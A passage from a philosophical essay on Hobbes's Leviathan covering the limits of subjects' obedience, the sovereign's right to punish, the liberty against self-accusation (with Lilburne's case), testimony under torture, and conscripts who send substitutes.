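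The evidence is weaker for Sreedhar's claim that subjects may use the right of self-defence "even in the absence of a direct attack". She cites Hobbes's remark in chapter 27 that a man has an excuse if "the terror of present death" compels him to break the law. This could cover a traveller whom bandits force at gunpoint to open the gate of a royal storehouse. The sovereign hasn't attacked him, but he may disobey the sovereign's law to stay alive. Martinich correctly objects that the passage is still about an immediate threat to life, and Sreedhar includes the same restriction when she states the right precisely.

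Martinich also defends the standard explanation of why subjects may resist wounds and imprisonment by appealing to Hobbes's reply to the "Foole", an imagined opponent who says it is sometimes reasonable to break a covenant. Hobbes answers that even if the covenant-breaker gets away with it, he could not reasonably have counted on doing so. Martinich argues that a man likewise can't reasonably count on surviving being wounded or imprisoned. This may explain why Hobbes lets people resist non-lethal force, but it doesn't explain why the son may refuse to kill his father.

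Sreedhar is therefore right that subjects keep more than the right to escape death. The additional grounds for disobedience also make subjects' own judgment more important, though some grounds are easier to apply than others. A son can recognise an order to kill his father without forming any opinion about how the country should be governed. Deciding whether a task is dishonourable is harder, because a proud man may think many tasks are.

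### Whether Hobbes had the idea of excluded reasons

Martinich objects that Hobbes has no concept of an exclusionary reason, and that Sreedhar redescribes parts of Hobbes's theory in Raz's terms and then treats Raz's theory as Hobbes's own. Sreedhar's evidence includes a passage from Hobbes's attack on private judgment in chapter 29. Martinich thinks Hobbes rejects private judgment for the simpler reason that subjects have given up the right to it, and giving up a right isn't the same as having a special kind of reason.

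The best reply comes from Hobbes's distinction between command and counsel in chapter 25, which Venezia uses to defend a reading much like Sreedhar's. Someone who gives counsel argues from the benefit to the hearer, while someone who commands says "do this" without "expecting other reason than the will of him that says it". Hobbes classes law as command. So if a doctor advises the ferryman to rest, the ferryman can ask whether rest would do him any good, but if the sovereign orders him to cross the river, the sovereign's will is supposed to be reason enough. Venezia concludes that the sovereign's commands replace other considerations, and finds further support in Hobbes's discussion of arbitration. Other philosophers, including H. L. A. Hart, have read Hobbes similarly.

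This shows that Hobbes had something close to the idea of an excluded reason, although he had no name for it. But his definition of command contains no exceptions, so it doesn't show that he thought a command excludes only *some* reasons. For that, Sreedhar has to rely on chapter 21 and on her principle that people transfer only the rights their covenant requires.

Venezia is cautious about the reading too. He leaves open whether Hobbes's psychology has room for reasons of this kind. In *Hobbes' two accounts of law and the structure of reasons* (2014), he argues that Hobbes's two accounts of how law affects a subject's reasoning are in tension. He also points out that Raz justifies authority on the ground that following it can serve a person's interests better than following his own judgment would, whereas Hobbes relies on a contract.

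Some philosophers doubt that anyone needs Raz's idea of exclusionary reasons. Himma (2024), in *The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons*, argues that good reasoning never requires them. One of Raz's examples is an investor who turns down a complicated offer at the end of an exhausting day because she doesn't trust her own judgment, not because she thinks the offer is bad. Himma replies that a balance of ordinary reasons describes her decision equally well. For instance, her tiredness makes a mistake more likely, which is an ordinary reason against signing.

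If he is right, Sreedhar could say that a command is a very weighty reason. But then a large enough loss of fares might outweigh it, and the ferryman would again have to weigh every order. She would do better to adopt Martinich's simpler account. If subjects must obey because they gave up the right to judge, they must obey only as far as they gave it up, and Hobbes says that they didn't give up all of it. So Martinich's objection counts against Sreedhar's use of Raz, but she can defend her conclusion about limited obedience without him.

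### A sovereign in name only

Martinich also objects that Sreedhar's sovereign is hardly absolute if his subjects may disobey him. Martinich imagines them assuring King James that he may command as he wishes and that they may do as they wish, and calls this a "quite condescending view of absolute sovereignty". Pomona College's *Hobbes on liberty* reports a related worry that no state could respect the liberties Hobbes allows and still have the minimum power a state needs.

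But on Sreedhar's view, subjects still may not do whatever they wish. The ferryman may refuse to cross the flooded river, but he must pay his taxes, keep off his neighbour's land, and carry grain on calm nights, even if he thinks the sovereign is a fool. If soldiers come to arrest him for refusing to cross, his neighbours must not protect him. The sovereign has no duty to respect the ferryman's liberty, and remains absolute in that he answers to no higher human authority.

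This reply is convincing as long as the permitted refusals are exceptions. It is much weaker when applied to another of Sreedhar's claims, that a subject has no obligation to obey if he "judges that the sovereign is not providing for his security". A subject who makes this judgment may refuse every order, including those that are safe to carry out. If frightened people can release themselves from obedience, Martinich is right that little remains of the sovereign's authority. He adds that the claim conflicts with Hobbes's attack on private judgment in chapter 29. The conflict comes from Hobbes's own rule that obedience lasts only as long as protection. Raz's idea can't resolve it, because a command can't exclude a subject's reasons once the person giving it is no longer his sovereign.

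### Declining to obey and dismissing a ruler

On Hampton's account, people who dismiss their ruler take away his right to command, so the ruler would wrong them if he went on punishing disobedience. Sreedhar's ferryman can't dismiss his ruler. When he refuses to cross the river, the sovereign is still his sovereign, and he must obey the next order that doesn't put him in danger. His refusal doesn't release anyone else from obedience or give his neighbours the right to choose a new ruler.

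Sreedhar's view comes closer to Hampton's when many people resist at once, because Sreedhar also defends a right of rebellion. In *Is Leviathan a "rebel's catechism"?*, Sreedhar (2010) acknowledges that much in Hobbes supports the usual reading, on which he prohibits rebellion absolutely. But a right to rebel is different from a right to dismiss the sovereign. If a whole valley took up arms, then on Hampton's account the people could remove the sovereign's authority by their own decision, and he would have no right to send troops against them. On Sreedhar's account, he could send the troops, the people could fight back, and neither side would do the other an injustice.

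## The condemned criminal and rights that impose no duties

Hobbes holds that a man condemned to death may fight his guards, even if a court convicted him of murder after a fair trial under a law he knew. The guards may still hang him, and neither side wrongs the other. His position is much the same as that of the people of a valley who take up arms.

Hobbes thinks everyone already accepts that condemned criminals have a right to resist, because we send them to execution under armed guard. But the guards show only that we expect criminals to resist. We also lock our doors against burglars, and nobody concludes that burglars have a right to break in. The guards are better evidence for a different step in Hobbes's argument, that nobody would rely on a condemned man's promise to go quietly.

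The royalist statesman Edward Hyde, Earl of Clarendon, thought Hobbes's position absurd. He wrote that "no man can legally take his life from him who may lawfully defend it" (quoted in Schrock, 1991, *The Rights To Punish and Resist Punishment in Hobbes's Leviathan*). He would be correct if the right of self-defence were a claim-right, since the executioner would then have a duty to stop. But two liberty-rights can conflict without contradiction. A boxer who enters the ring accepts that his opponent may hit him, but doesn't promise to stand still. Hobbes's subject is in a similar position when he says "Kill me, or my fellow, if you please".

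But boxers have no authority over each other, while a sovereign is supposed to have authority over the criminal he punishes. Hobbes therefore has to explain how the sovereign's right to hang a man differs from a boxer's right to hit his opponent.

### Where the right to punish comes from

Hobbes gives his explanation in chapter 28, *Of Punishments and Rewards*, which Standard Ebooks publishes in modern spelling. He defines punishment as an evil that a public authority inflicts on someone it has judged to have broken the law, in order to make people more willing to obey. He then asks "by what door" the right to punish came in.

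Subjects can't have given the sovereign the right to punish them. Nobody covenants not to resist violence, so nobody can have meant to give another person a right to lay violent hands on him. Subjects do promise to help the sovereign punish other people, but Hobbes says this promise gives the sovereign no right to punish unless the person making it had that right himself.

Hobbes answers that the sovereign already had the right, because the right of nature lets anyone hurt or kill others to preserve himself. Only the subjects laid down this right, so it was "not given, but left to him, and to him only". By laying it down, they "strengthened him to use his own".

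For example, on an island of a hundred people with no ruler, Ruth may kill a thief she considers dangerous, but his brother may fight her, and anyone who considers Ruth dangerous may kill her first. Then the others make her sovereign. She is no freer to kill the thief than before, but his brother has given up the right to defend him, and everyone else has promised to help her. Only the thief may still resist her.

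Course notes from Pomona College point out one difficulty with this account. Most crimes don't endanger the sovereign's life, so it is hard to see how punishing them could be self-preservation. The notes suggest in reply that a sovereign who left crime unpunished would eventually lose the state and perhaps his life. This answer seems adequate, since the right of nature lets each person judge what his safety requires.

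The other, harder difficulty is that the covenant creates the sovereign, who therefore can't have kept a right from a time before he existed, as Ristroph (2009) observes in *Respect and Resistance in Punishment Theory*. Hobbes's explanation works best for a monarch, who was a man before he became king and could have kept his own right of nature. If the sovereign is an assembly, one could say that its members kept their rights and now use them together, but a member whom the assembly votes to hang has not kept the right to hang people as he sees fit.

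### Schrock's charge

Schrock concludes that Hobbes never finds a right to punish. Since Hobbes thinks people won't keep their covenants without the fear of punishment, Schrock infers that Hobbes has also failed to give us a sovereign or a commonwealth.

According to Petrakis, Schrock reaches this conclusion by assuming that people can authorise an action only by transferring a right to do it. Subjects can't transfer the right to resist violence, so on this assumption they can't authorise their own punishment. This leaves the sovereign with only his natural liberty to hurt people he considers dangerous. Everyone had that liberty in the state of nature, where nobody could punish because nobody was a public authority.

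Yet Hobbes says in chapter 18 that each subject is the author of everything the sovereign does, and he includes punishment among the sovereign's rights. If the condemned man is the author of his own hanging, the right to hang him seems to come from him, but Hobbes denies this in chapter 28.

Schrock also thinks that other commentators are too relaxed about the right to resist. Warrender, for instance, says that the sovereign and the man he is trying to kill may both be completely justified, and calls such situations typical of Hobbes. Schrock thinks the picture of a criminal walking between armed guards makes the right look more limited than it is. The criminal has kept part of the right of nature, which Hobbes describes as the right "By all means we can, to defend our selves". A man awaiting execution may presumably bribe his jailer or set fire to the prison, as well as struggle on the scaffold.

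This is a fair warning about how much the right permits, but it doesn't show that the sovereign has no right of his own. Schrock needs the assumption about authorisation to show that.

### Authorising without transferring

Petrakis rejects this assumption. In the covenant of chapter 17, each person says, "I authorise and give up my right of governing myself", which Petrakis reads as two separate acts. One can do either without the other. For example, I could promise to obey a tyrant in return for regular payments without accepting responsibility for anything he does.

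A person can also authorise something he has no right to do. In chapter 27, Hobbes considers a man who gets someone else to break the law for him. The man can't complain of the crime against the person who carried it out, and both are guilty. He had no right to break the law, so he had no such right to transfer, but the crime is still his. Most legal systems treat a person who hires a killer in much the same way.

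If Petrakis is correct, the condemned man can be the author of his own hanging even though he gave the sovereign no right to hang him and kept his own right to resist. The sovereign's liberty to use violence comes from the right of nature, and the subjects' authorisation makes that violence a public act and therefore punishment. Petrakis takes this account from the Hobbes scholar Arthur Yates, who thinks the puzzle in chapter 28 is how subjects could give the sovereign a right to punish that none of them ever had. Yates answers that they didn't need to, because authorisation "laundered" the sovereign's natural right.

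A remark later in the same chapter strongly supports this reading. Hobbes says that harm inflicted by a usurper is an act of hostility and not punishment, because a usurper's acts "have not for author the person condemned". This implies that when the punishment is lawful, the condemned man is its author.

The remark counts against a compromise that David Gauthier and Ristroph favour, in which each subject authorises the punishment of everyone except himself. Ristroph thinks that a criminal returns himself and the sovereign to a state of nature with each other, while both remain under the covenant in relation to everyone else. The sovereign then acts against him by natural right and on the authority of the other subjects, so the criminal's punishment is "imperfectly legitimate".

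Petrakis objects that this would leave a thief no better off than a rebel, whom the penalties set by law no longer protect. If the law sets a fine for poaching and the sovereign hangs a poacher, Hobbes counts the excess as hostility. He also says that hurting an accused man before his trial, more than is needed to hold him, is against the law of nature. These rules make little sense if the poacher left civil society when he shot the deer.

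However, Petrakis goes too far when he says that authorisation forces the sovereign to use violence only through legal forms. Subjects authorise *all* the sovereign's acts, and on Hobbes's view Uriah had authorised even the death that David arranged for him without a trial. Hobbes says in chapter 28 that punishing innocent subjects violates the law of nature, but no subject can call the sovereign to account for it. Authorisation explains why a hanged man can't accuse his sovereign of injustice, whether or not he was tried.

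Hobbes's sovereign does have a right to punish, though it is an unusual one. It is only a liberty against the condemned man, who has no duty to submit, just as a boxer has no duty to let his opponent hit him. But unlike a boxer's right, it is much stronger against everyone else, because they have promised not to rescue the condemned man and to help the sovereign punish him.

### One man with two wills

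Petrakis thinks a puzzle remains. When subjects set up a sovereign, they submit their wills to his. If the sovereign wills that a murderer should hang, the murderer owns that will, but he also wills his own escape, so he seems to have two contradictory wills. Hobbes compares injustice to contradicting oneself in a debate, and elsewhere he counts absurd speech as a kind of madness. One would therefore expect him to call the murderer mad for resisting, but he defends the murderer's right to resist.

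Petrakis reconstructs Hobbes's theory of madness, which he thinks covers people whose passions or thoughts lead them to deliberate badly. By this standard the criminal is mad when he breaks the law but sane when he resists the penalty. Petrakis finds this inconsistent and attributes it to the wide range of punishments that Hobbes lets people resist. This is one of his reasons for limiting the right of resistance to cases of death and extreme suffering.

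I don't think there is a contradiction, because owning an act means being responsible for it, which is different from wanting it to happen. Suppose a lawyer and her partners authorise one of the partners to bring lawsuits for the firm, and he sues her for money she owes it. The lawsuit is partly hers, since she is a member of the firm and gave him his authority, but nobody would think she was mad to defend herself in court.

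Hobbes's comparison with debate also gives Petrakis less support than it seems to. The murderer accepted that the sovereign might kill him, but he never promised to hold still, so struggling doesn't undo anything he willingly did.

There is also a simpler explanation of why the same man could be foolish to commit the crime and sensible to resist. As Ristroph says, Hobbes thinks obeying the law is the best way to stay alive, so crime is usually a miscalculation. Once the man is caught and faces death, obedience no longer keeps him safe.

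Petrakis's proposal to narrow the right wouldn't solve the puzzle in the central case, that of a man facing execution. He would still have the right to resist, and so would still have two wills. The proposal removes the second will only where the state has abolished execution and torture.

### Whether Hohfeld's categories fit

The distinction between liberty-rights and claim-rights comes from the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld, who sorted the legal uses of "right" into four kinds and paired each with its effect on other people. Curran (2010), in *Blinded by the Light of Hohfeld*, accepts Hohfeld's definitions but rejects his view that only a claim is properly called a right.

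Curran thinks this opinion has led readers of Hobbes to belittle the rights he describes. Hampton, for example, concludes that they aren't moral rights, and the legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein calls the right of self-defence a "mere liberty right".

Curran prefers to start, as Hobbes does, with the idea that every right is a liberty, and then to ask what protects each one. Some liberties, like the right to everything in the state of nature, have no protection. Others gain some protection when people give up competing rights. Curran thinks this approach lets us discuss rights that other people's duties protect only indirectly, which are easy to overlook if we recognise only claims as rights.

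Curran also shows that Hobbes must mean more by "liberty" here than his official definition, the absence of external obstacles. Two guards gripping a man's arms are an external obstacle, yet Hobbes says the man has the liberty to disobey. He must mean that the man has no obligation to go with them.

All this helps us read Hobbes, but nothing protects the condemned man's right to resist. The sovereign has promised him nothing, and his neighbours have promised to help punish him. His right is a plain liberty-right, and calling it that does not belittle rights that have more protection.

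Ristroph has a different doubt about Hohfeld's categories. She says Hobbes's rights don't quite match Hohfeld's liberties, because a liberty in Hohfeld's sense implies a "no-right" in other people. But a "no-right" here only means that others have no claim to the man's submission, which is what Hobbes says about the sovereign. The sovereign could not have brought such a claim from the state of nature because, as the notes from Pomona College explain, claim-rights exist only where other people have duties, and nobody there had any.

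Another of Hohfeld's categories, the immunity, helps explain how a right that imposes no duties on anyone could still limit a sovereign. A person has an immunity when someone else lacks the power to change his rights or duties in some respect. Hobbes's sovereign can pass a law that gives a man a duty to pay a new tax, but no law can give him a duty to submit to execution without resisting. The right to resist therefore limits the duties the sovereign can create, but not his freedom to execute people.

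### Blameless resistance and the penalty for escape

Ristroph argues that Hobbes was right to think a punishment can be legitimate even if it isn't wrong to resist it, though many people assume otherwise. Executing a murderer may make everyone else safer, and they have authorised it, but it can't help to preserve the murderer. He therefore isn't to blame if he tries to escape, and the state may legitimately stop him.

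Schrock finds this disturbing. He compares the condemned man with Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could not follow the Sirens' song. Homer would have treated Odysseus's escape as a moral loss, but Hobbes sees none in the murderer's escape. Ristroph replies that Hobbes does care who wins, because the sovereign acts with authority and for other people's benefit, while the criminal acts only for himself. The murderer's escape would make everyone else less safe, which is a serious loss even if he wrongs nobody by escaping.

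Ristroph also thinks this view shows criminals more respect than the theory that they deserve to suffer. The philosopher Herbert Morris argued that a criminal takes an unfair advantage over people who restrain themselves, and that we treat him as a responsible person when we punish him to restore the balance. Ristroph doubts that many prisoners feel respected by such punishment. She would rather admit that the punishment is bad for the criminal and that he has every reason to avoid it.

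In practice, resisting is often unwise. Ristroph mentions Victor Harris, who in 2001 fled from the police to avoid a speeding ticket. A deputy rammed his car off the road, leaving him quadriplegic. She accepts that physical resistance is usually futile in a country like the United States, but thinks it is still rational where there is some hope of success.

American law treats escape from custody as a separate crime with its own penalty. On Ristroph's reading of Hobbes, however, Socrates would have been blameless if he had escaped from prison with his friend Crito. If escape is blameless, the state may seem to have no grounds for punishing it.

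If the prisoner's right to escape is only a liberty, the sovereign could still punish him for escaping, just as Hobbes lets a frightened soldier refuse to fight and still lets the sovereign execute him for refusing. The sovereign may certainly recapture the prisoner and make him serve the rest of his sentence. But any extra penalty has to be justified as a way to discourage escapes, not as punishment for a wrong the prisoner did by leaving.

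Hobbes's rules in chapter 28 limit which penalties count as punishment. There must already be a law against escape, because harm inflicted for something that was legal at the time is hostility. The penalty must also have some chance of making people more obedient. The threat of an extra year might deter a thief with six months left to serve from escaping, but it is useless against a man about to be hanged. The state can hardly threaten him with anything worse, so it has to rely on guarding him well.

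## Refusing to accuse oneself and testimony under torture

The state has to find out what a man did before it can condemn him, and often he knows that better than anyone. But in chapter 21 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes says that a man whom the sovereign questions about his own crime "is not bound (without assurance of Pardon) to confesse it". He may refuse even though nobody is attacking him yet, so the true liberties cover more than fighting off an attacker.

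### From accusation to force

Hobbes gives his argument about self-accusation in chapter 14, straight after saying that a covenant not to resist force is void. In the state of nature everyone is his own judge, so there is no court in which to bring an accusation.

1. Accusation leads to punishment.
2. Punishment is force.
3. Nobody has a duty not to resist force.
4. So nobody has a duty to accuse himself, unless he has an assurance of pardon.

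The inference needs further support, because a man who confesses can still resist his execution later, so he could apparently promise to confess and keep his right to resist. The order of chapter 21 suggests an answer. Hobbes puts the paragraph on confession between the command to kill oneself, which a subject may disobey, and the remark that allowing the sovereign to kill me doesn't bind me to kill myself. A man who confesses to a hanging offence helps to bring about his own execution, and he hasn't promised to do that by accepting that the sovereign may punish him.

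On this reading, the liberty covers silence but not everything that might keep a suspect out of prison. If a magistrate asks a merchant whether she has been smuggling wine, she may decline to answer. The liberty doesn't extend to burning her ledgers or bribing the boatman, because the law forbids those acts and Hobbes defines the true liberties as things a subject may refuse to do. He doesn't say whether she may lie. The only false answers he expressly excuses are those given under torture.

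The merchant's silence fits the narrow view of the liberties fairly well. Sheridan holds that self-preservation justifies disobedience in "only the most strictly delineated contexts", and the merchant judges only that an answer would hurt her. She needs no opinion on whether the wine duty is fair. But her case doesn't fit Martinich's restriction to imminent danger, because her punishment may be weeks away and no one is using force on her now. A defender of the narrow view therefore has to add that subjects needn't help bring force on themselves. This addition barely hinders the sovereign, who can still question the boatman and search her cellar.

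Hobbes's wording also covers crimes punished only by a fine, since he calls punishment force without distinguishing between kinds. His reason is weaker for these crimes, because in *De Cive* subjects promise not to withhold their wealth from the ruler, and most people can pay a fine without danger to life or limb.

### Why a pardon changes the result

A pardon removes the argument's first premise, that accusation leads to punishment. The merchant then has no force to resist, and she again has a duty to answer. In *De Cive*, Hobbes says simply that no compact obliges anyone to accuse himself. He added the condition about pardon in *Leviathan*, which narrowed the liberty and gave the sovereign a way to get information he badly needs. If the merchant's partners also land weapons for an invader, the sovereign can pardon her and then require her to explain what they did together.

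The condition also shows that disgrace alone doesn't excuse silence about one's own crimes. Once the merchant is pardoned, she has to tell what she did, even if she loses her customers and friends.

Neither passage explains what counts as an "assurance" of pardon. The sovereign makes no covenant with his subjects, so a pardon gives the merchant no right against him, and he would do her no injustice if he heard her confession and hanged her anyway. Her assurance therefore has to be a good reason to expect him to keep his word, such as his past conduct or his interest in having the next suspect believe him. A sovereign who regularly went back on his pardons would soon be unable to assure anyone, and then nobody would have a duty to confess.

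### A father, wife or benefactor

Hobbes says that "the same is also true" of accusing people whose condemnation would make the witness miserable, such as a father, wife or benefactor. The list in *De Cive* also includes a son, and describes the benefactor as the person who provides one's living. Chapter 21 of *Leviathan* mentions only a man's own crimes, but it gives subjects liberty wherever their right cannot be transferred by covenant, so they may also refuse to accuse these people.

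Hobbes relies on two grounds here that are easy to confuse. The first is that a son whose evidence led to his father's hanging would have a bitter life. The second is that such evidence is unreliable. Hobbes says that we presume nature has corrupted an unwilling son's testimony, that courts should therefore not accept it, and that no one is obliged to give evidence that should not be believed.

The two grounds, unreliability and misery, can lead to different results. Suppose the son knows that his father buried stolen silver under a pear tree. The court can check his testimony by digging, so unreliability gives him no reason to stay silent, but his father's death would make him just as miserable. A man who has to testify about a business rival he hates may be even less reliable than the son, but the rival's conviction would delight him, and Hobbes doesn't exempt him. So although Hobbes presents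 unreliability as the reason, misery explains much better why he lists these people and not others.

The unreliability of such testimony fits the narrow view, because the sovereign loses nothing by giving up worthless evidence. The broad view better fits Hobbes's appeal to the misery a son would suffer if his father were condemned, since the son is in no physical danger and his silence may let a guilty man go free. Allowing that silence is a concession, given how little Hobbes usually lets subjects do for one another. The son still may not fight the officers who come for his father, because nobody may resist the sovereign's officers to defend another person.

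The passage is therefore good evidence that subjects keep a right to more than bare life, though it doesn't show that they keep a right to live comfortably. The death of a parent, or the ruin of the person who feeds you, is much worse than discomfort, and Petrakis can include both under his limit of extreme suffering.

The liberty to refuse belongs to the witness, not the accused. Hobbes presumes corruption only in testimony that is "not willingly given", so a court may hear a son who chooses to testify against his father, and the father has no right to silence him.

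### What a tortured man says

In the same paragraph, Hobbes argues that what a man confesses under torture should not count as sufficient testimony, because it serves to relieve his own pain, not to inform his torturers. A witness normally speaks to inform the court, but a man under torture will say whatever he expects to stop the pain. If his torturers want the name of an accomplice, the name of an innocent neighbour may stop it just as well.

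Hobbes also says that a man who accuses someone under torture does nothing wrong, whether the accusation is true or false, because he makes it by the right of preserving his own life. *De Cive* extends this to a man who doesn't answer at all. The claim is startling when the man names an innocent neighbour, and it would be much worse if the court could then hang the neighbour on his word. The neighbour's main protection is Hobbes's rule that accusations made under torture don't count as testimony.

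But Hobbes still allows torture itself as a "means of conjecture, and light" in a further inquiry, and *De Cive* permits its use in public trials to force an answer. If a tortured man says that the knife is at the bottom of a well, the officers may go and look, and if they find it, the knife is evidence in its own right. Hobbes's argument even suggests that torture might produce the truth when a guilty man knows that the officers will check the well and come back if it is empty, since he then has some reason to be honest. No true answer from an innocent man would satisfy them, so he can only make something up.

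Chapter 14 does not forbid any of this. The closest Hobbes comes to a prohibition is the rule in chapter 28 against hurting an untried man more than is needed to keep him in custody. Most torture of suspects seems to break that rule, so the rule is hard to reconcile with what Hobbes allows in chapter 14. Even if it applies, a sovereign who breaks it is accountable only to God.

### Lilburne and the oath

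Many of Hobbes's English readers could remember courts that had demanded the kind of promise he calls void. The Library of Congress' *John Lilburne, Oaths and the Cruel Trilemma* (2013) describes the *ex officio* oath, which church courts used especially against dissenting clergy. The judge made the suspect swear before God to answer any question truthfully, without telling him the details of the charge. The suspect could lie and lose his soul, refuse and be punished for contempt, or tell the truth and convict himself. The oath usually worked because most suspects were pious.

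The Star Chamber, a court that acted on the king's authority, used the oath too. In December 1637 the authorities arrested John Lilburne, later a leader of the Levellers (a movement for popular sovereignty and equality under the law), on suspicion of distributing an unlicensed book that called the bishops servants of Satan. He agreed to answer whether he had printed or imported banned books, but refused to take the oath or to answer anything broader, "for fear that with my answer, I may do myself hurt". The court fined him £500. In April 1638 an executioner whipped him through the streets behind an ox-cart, as many as 200 times, and he then stood in the pillory, where he lectured the crowd until officers gagged him. According to the Missouri Bar's *The Enduring Lesson of John Lilburne's Saga*, the court also ordered him held in prison until he took the oath.

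Parliament later freed Lilburne, and in 1641 it abolished the Star Chamber and the High Commission, the chief church court that had used the oath. *De Cive* appeared the following year. Hobbes doesn't mention Lilburne in these passages, and he argues from what people can covenant to do, whereas Lilburne appealed to the law of God and later to Magna Carta. Lilburne was willing to discuss the offence itself and objected to questions that strayed from it, but Hobbes excuses a man from answering questions about the offence and gives no general right to refuse irrelevant ones.

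Hobbes's account of oaths in *De Cive* would have helped Lilburne more. An oath adds nothing to the obligation of a contract. It only makes people more afraid of breaking their word, because they have called down God's punishment on themselves if they do. But breaking an oath can provoke that punishment only if the breach is unlawful, and it is unlawful only if the contract was binding. Since a compact to accuse oneself doesn't bind, swearing to it changes nothing. A suspect who accepted this could take the oath and then stay silent about his crime without fearing for his soul. Few Puritans, however, are likely to have trusted Hobbes's theology that far.

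Historians disagree about how much these events contributed to the modern right to silence. *The Privilege against Self-Incrimination from Early Origins to Judges' Rules* challenges the usual account, which is that the right entered English common law by the middle of the seventeenth century, after the two courts were abolished. Chief Justice Earl Warren relied on much the same account in *Miranda v. Arizona* (1966), a leading American case on the right to silence, and called Lilburne's trial the critical event.

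Later research has weakened this account by finding both earlier and later origins for the privilege. Helmholz (1990), in *Origins of the Privilege against Self-Incrimination*, shows from documents that the mixture of Roman and church law on the European continent had long recognised the privilege, and that English church courts heard arguments for it before the common lawyers took it up. *Taking the Fifth* reports Charles Gray's finding that earlier scholars misread the proceedings against Lilburne, and John Langbein's argument that the privilege of criminal defendants grew out of changes in eighteenth-century trials. *The Historical Origins of the Privilege Against Self-Incrimination at Common Law* likewise calls the privilege "the work of defense counsel", who came into the criminal courts in that period.

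Hobbes's idea that nobody must accuse himself resembles a rule that church lawyers had argued for long before him, but if these historians are right, ordinary English criminal courts did not follow such a rule in 1651. Hobbes added a reason that depends on neither religion nor English custom, though it gives the suspect much less protection than the modern right does.

### What a Hobbesian suspect lacks

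The modern privilege is a claim-right because it places duties on the state. In the United States, under the Fifth Amendment, the government must "shoulder the entire load" of proving its case, a Supreme Court phrase that *A Peculiar Privilege in Historical Perspective* quotes. The suspect may choose whether to speak, and officials must not force him.

Hobbes's suspect has only a liberty-right to stay silent. He does no injustice by refusing to answer, but the magistrate may keep asking and may have him tortured. The sovereign can presumably also punish him for his silence, as he can for other permitted refusals. On Hobbes's principles, Lilburne did no injustice by refusing the oath, and the Star Chamber did him none by having him whipped, if it acted on the sovereign's authority.

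*A Peculiar Privilege in Historical Perspective* also argues that the Fifth Amendment was originally meant to outlaw torture and other improper ways of getting answers, not to let defendants refuse incriminating questions. If so, the original privilege was almost the reverse of Hobbes's, since he lets the suspect refuse to answer but also lets the state torture him.

Modern defenders of the privilege give several moral reasons for it, only some of which Hobbes could accept. *Is the Privilege a Good Idea?* lists several. One is that we hesitate to say anyone has a moral duty to bring imprisonment on himself, which is very close to Hobbes's own view. Another is that a government disrespects a person when it "uses him as the means of his own destruction". Hobbes could not accept this complaint about the government's conduct, because his subjects have authorised whatever their sovereign does.

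Gutnick Allen gives a more favourable picture, in which due process and legal rights are part of Hobbesian punishment. This is partly right, because the sovereign can give suspects by statute what the covenant doesn't. He could forbid his judges to use torture or to punish silence, and a suspect could then rely on that law in court for as long as the sovereign kept it. But in *Rights of the Individual*, a reprinted extract from chapter 21, Hobbes says that a grant of liberty is void if it would leave the sovereign unable to protect his subjects. The sovereign judges what protection requires, so he could set the statute aside whenever he decided the country's safety depended on a suspect's answer.

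## The soldier who avoids battle or sends a substitute

Hobbes lets a man ordered into battle refuse only if his refusal doesn't defeat the purpose of having a state. The man may therefore have to judge much more than a suspect who refuses to confess, who has to judge only whether his answer would hurt him. Whether a refusal defeats the state's purpose seems to be a question about public safety, which subjects are supposed to leave to the sovereign.

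### The test in chapter 21

In paragraph 15 of chapter 21, Hobbes explains why a subject may sometimes have a duty to carry out a dangerous or dishonourable order. The words of submission can't create this duty, because they promise no actions of the subject's own, so it must come from the purpose of submission, which is peace and defence. Hobbes concludes that a subject is free to refuse unless his refusal "frustrates the end for which the sovereignty was ordained".

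Hobbes doesn't say whether this test applies to one man's refusal or to everyone's. An army of twenty thousand rarely loses because one man stays at home, so if the test applies to each man's refusal separately, hardly anybody has a duty to fight. But the army would certainly lose if they all stayed at home, so if the test applies to everyone's refusal together, it may seem that nobody is free to refuse.

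Sreedhar suggests a middle position between these results in *In Harm's Way*, a chapter in Lloyd's *Hobbes Today* (2013). She thinks subjects keep a right if all of them could keep it without reducing the sovereign's absolute power. We should therefore ask what would happen if everyone used a particular excuse, such as sending a substitute, rather than if everyone simply refused.

Commentators also disagree about what Hobbes expects of subjects in an ordinary war. Sreedhar says that Deborah Baumgold and Johann Sommerville assume subjects generally have to fight when ordered, whereas she thinks they are generally free not to. The text supports her, since Hobbes writes in the margin that subjects are not bound to warfare "unless they voluntarily undertake it". He also says in chapter 28 that nobody has a duty to leave his private business and serve the public without pay, unless the service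 cannot otherwise be done. But subjects have to pay for the war, and they may have to house soldiers or make weapons, because such work normally involves little danger.

### Substitutes and cowards

For example, a king orders a county to supply a thousand soldiers, and his officers choose a baker named Peter as one of them. If Peter pays a fit neighbour to go instead, the king still gets a thousand soldiers. Sreedhar points out that this would be true even if many of the others did the same. Hobbes requires only that the substitute be "sufficient", which rules out anyone unfit to fight.

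In practice, only people with money can hire a substitute. Sreedhar is troubled that Hobbes's view seems to depend on a class of people poor enough to risk their lives for wages. The king may gain from the exchange, because a frightened conscript is permitted to run from the battlefield but a substitute who enlists for pay is not.

Hobbes's allowance for "natural timorousness" is harder to reconcile with the test, because the king may have no army if every frightened man may go home. Hobbes says that men who run away out of fear act dishonourably but not unjustly, because he defines injustice as breaking a covenant and they never promised their neighbours that they would be brave. A man who runs away to help the enemy does break his covenant.

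Sreedhar considers two explanations of this allowance. The first is that a sovereign knows some men will run and can plan for the losses. The second, which she prefers, is that the excuse follows from the general right of self-preservation, which also protects the starving thief. I think the first is closer to the text. Hobbes begins the paragraph on soldiers with "Upon this ground", which refers to the test about the purpose of sovereignty. He also withdraws the excuse for enlisted men and in a national emergency, where such losses would harm the sovereign most. If the excuse came directly from a right that no covenant can transfer, it should not lapse so easily.

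In the Latin edition of 1668, Hobbes even says that something "is to be subtracted from the supreme right" because some men are naturally timid. This is a problem for the view that the liberties take nothing from the sovereign. But the sovereign loses little, because he may still punish refusal with death. If Peter has a one-in-ten chance of dying in battle and will almost certainly hang if he stays at home, he has good reason to go, however frightened he is.

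An article from the Carnegie Council (2004) on David Rodin's book *War and Self Defense* describes a "conscription paradox" in modern states. If a state may make war because its citizens have a right to defend themselves, it is hard to explain how it can order them to die. Hobbes avoids most of this paradox because the sovereign's right to conscript a subject doesn't give the subject a duty to go.

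Hobbes does not expect women to fight, and he describes timid men as having "feminine courage". Parsons (2020), in *Contract, Gender, and the Emergence of the Civil-Military Distinction*, argues that Hobbes, like Grotius, Pufendorf and Locke, can justify military duty only by assuming that men should be willing to sacrifice themselves for their families and communities. This assumption helps explain why Hobbes thinks flight disgraces a man. It explains the duty to fight less well, because he excuses men who lack the courage others expect of them.

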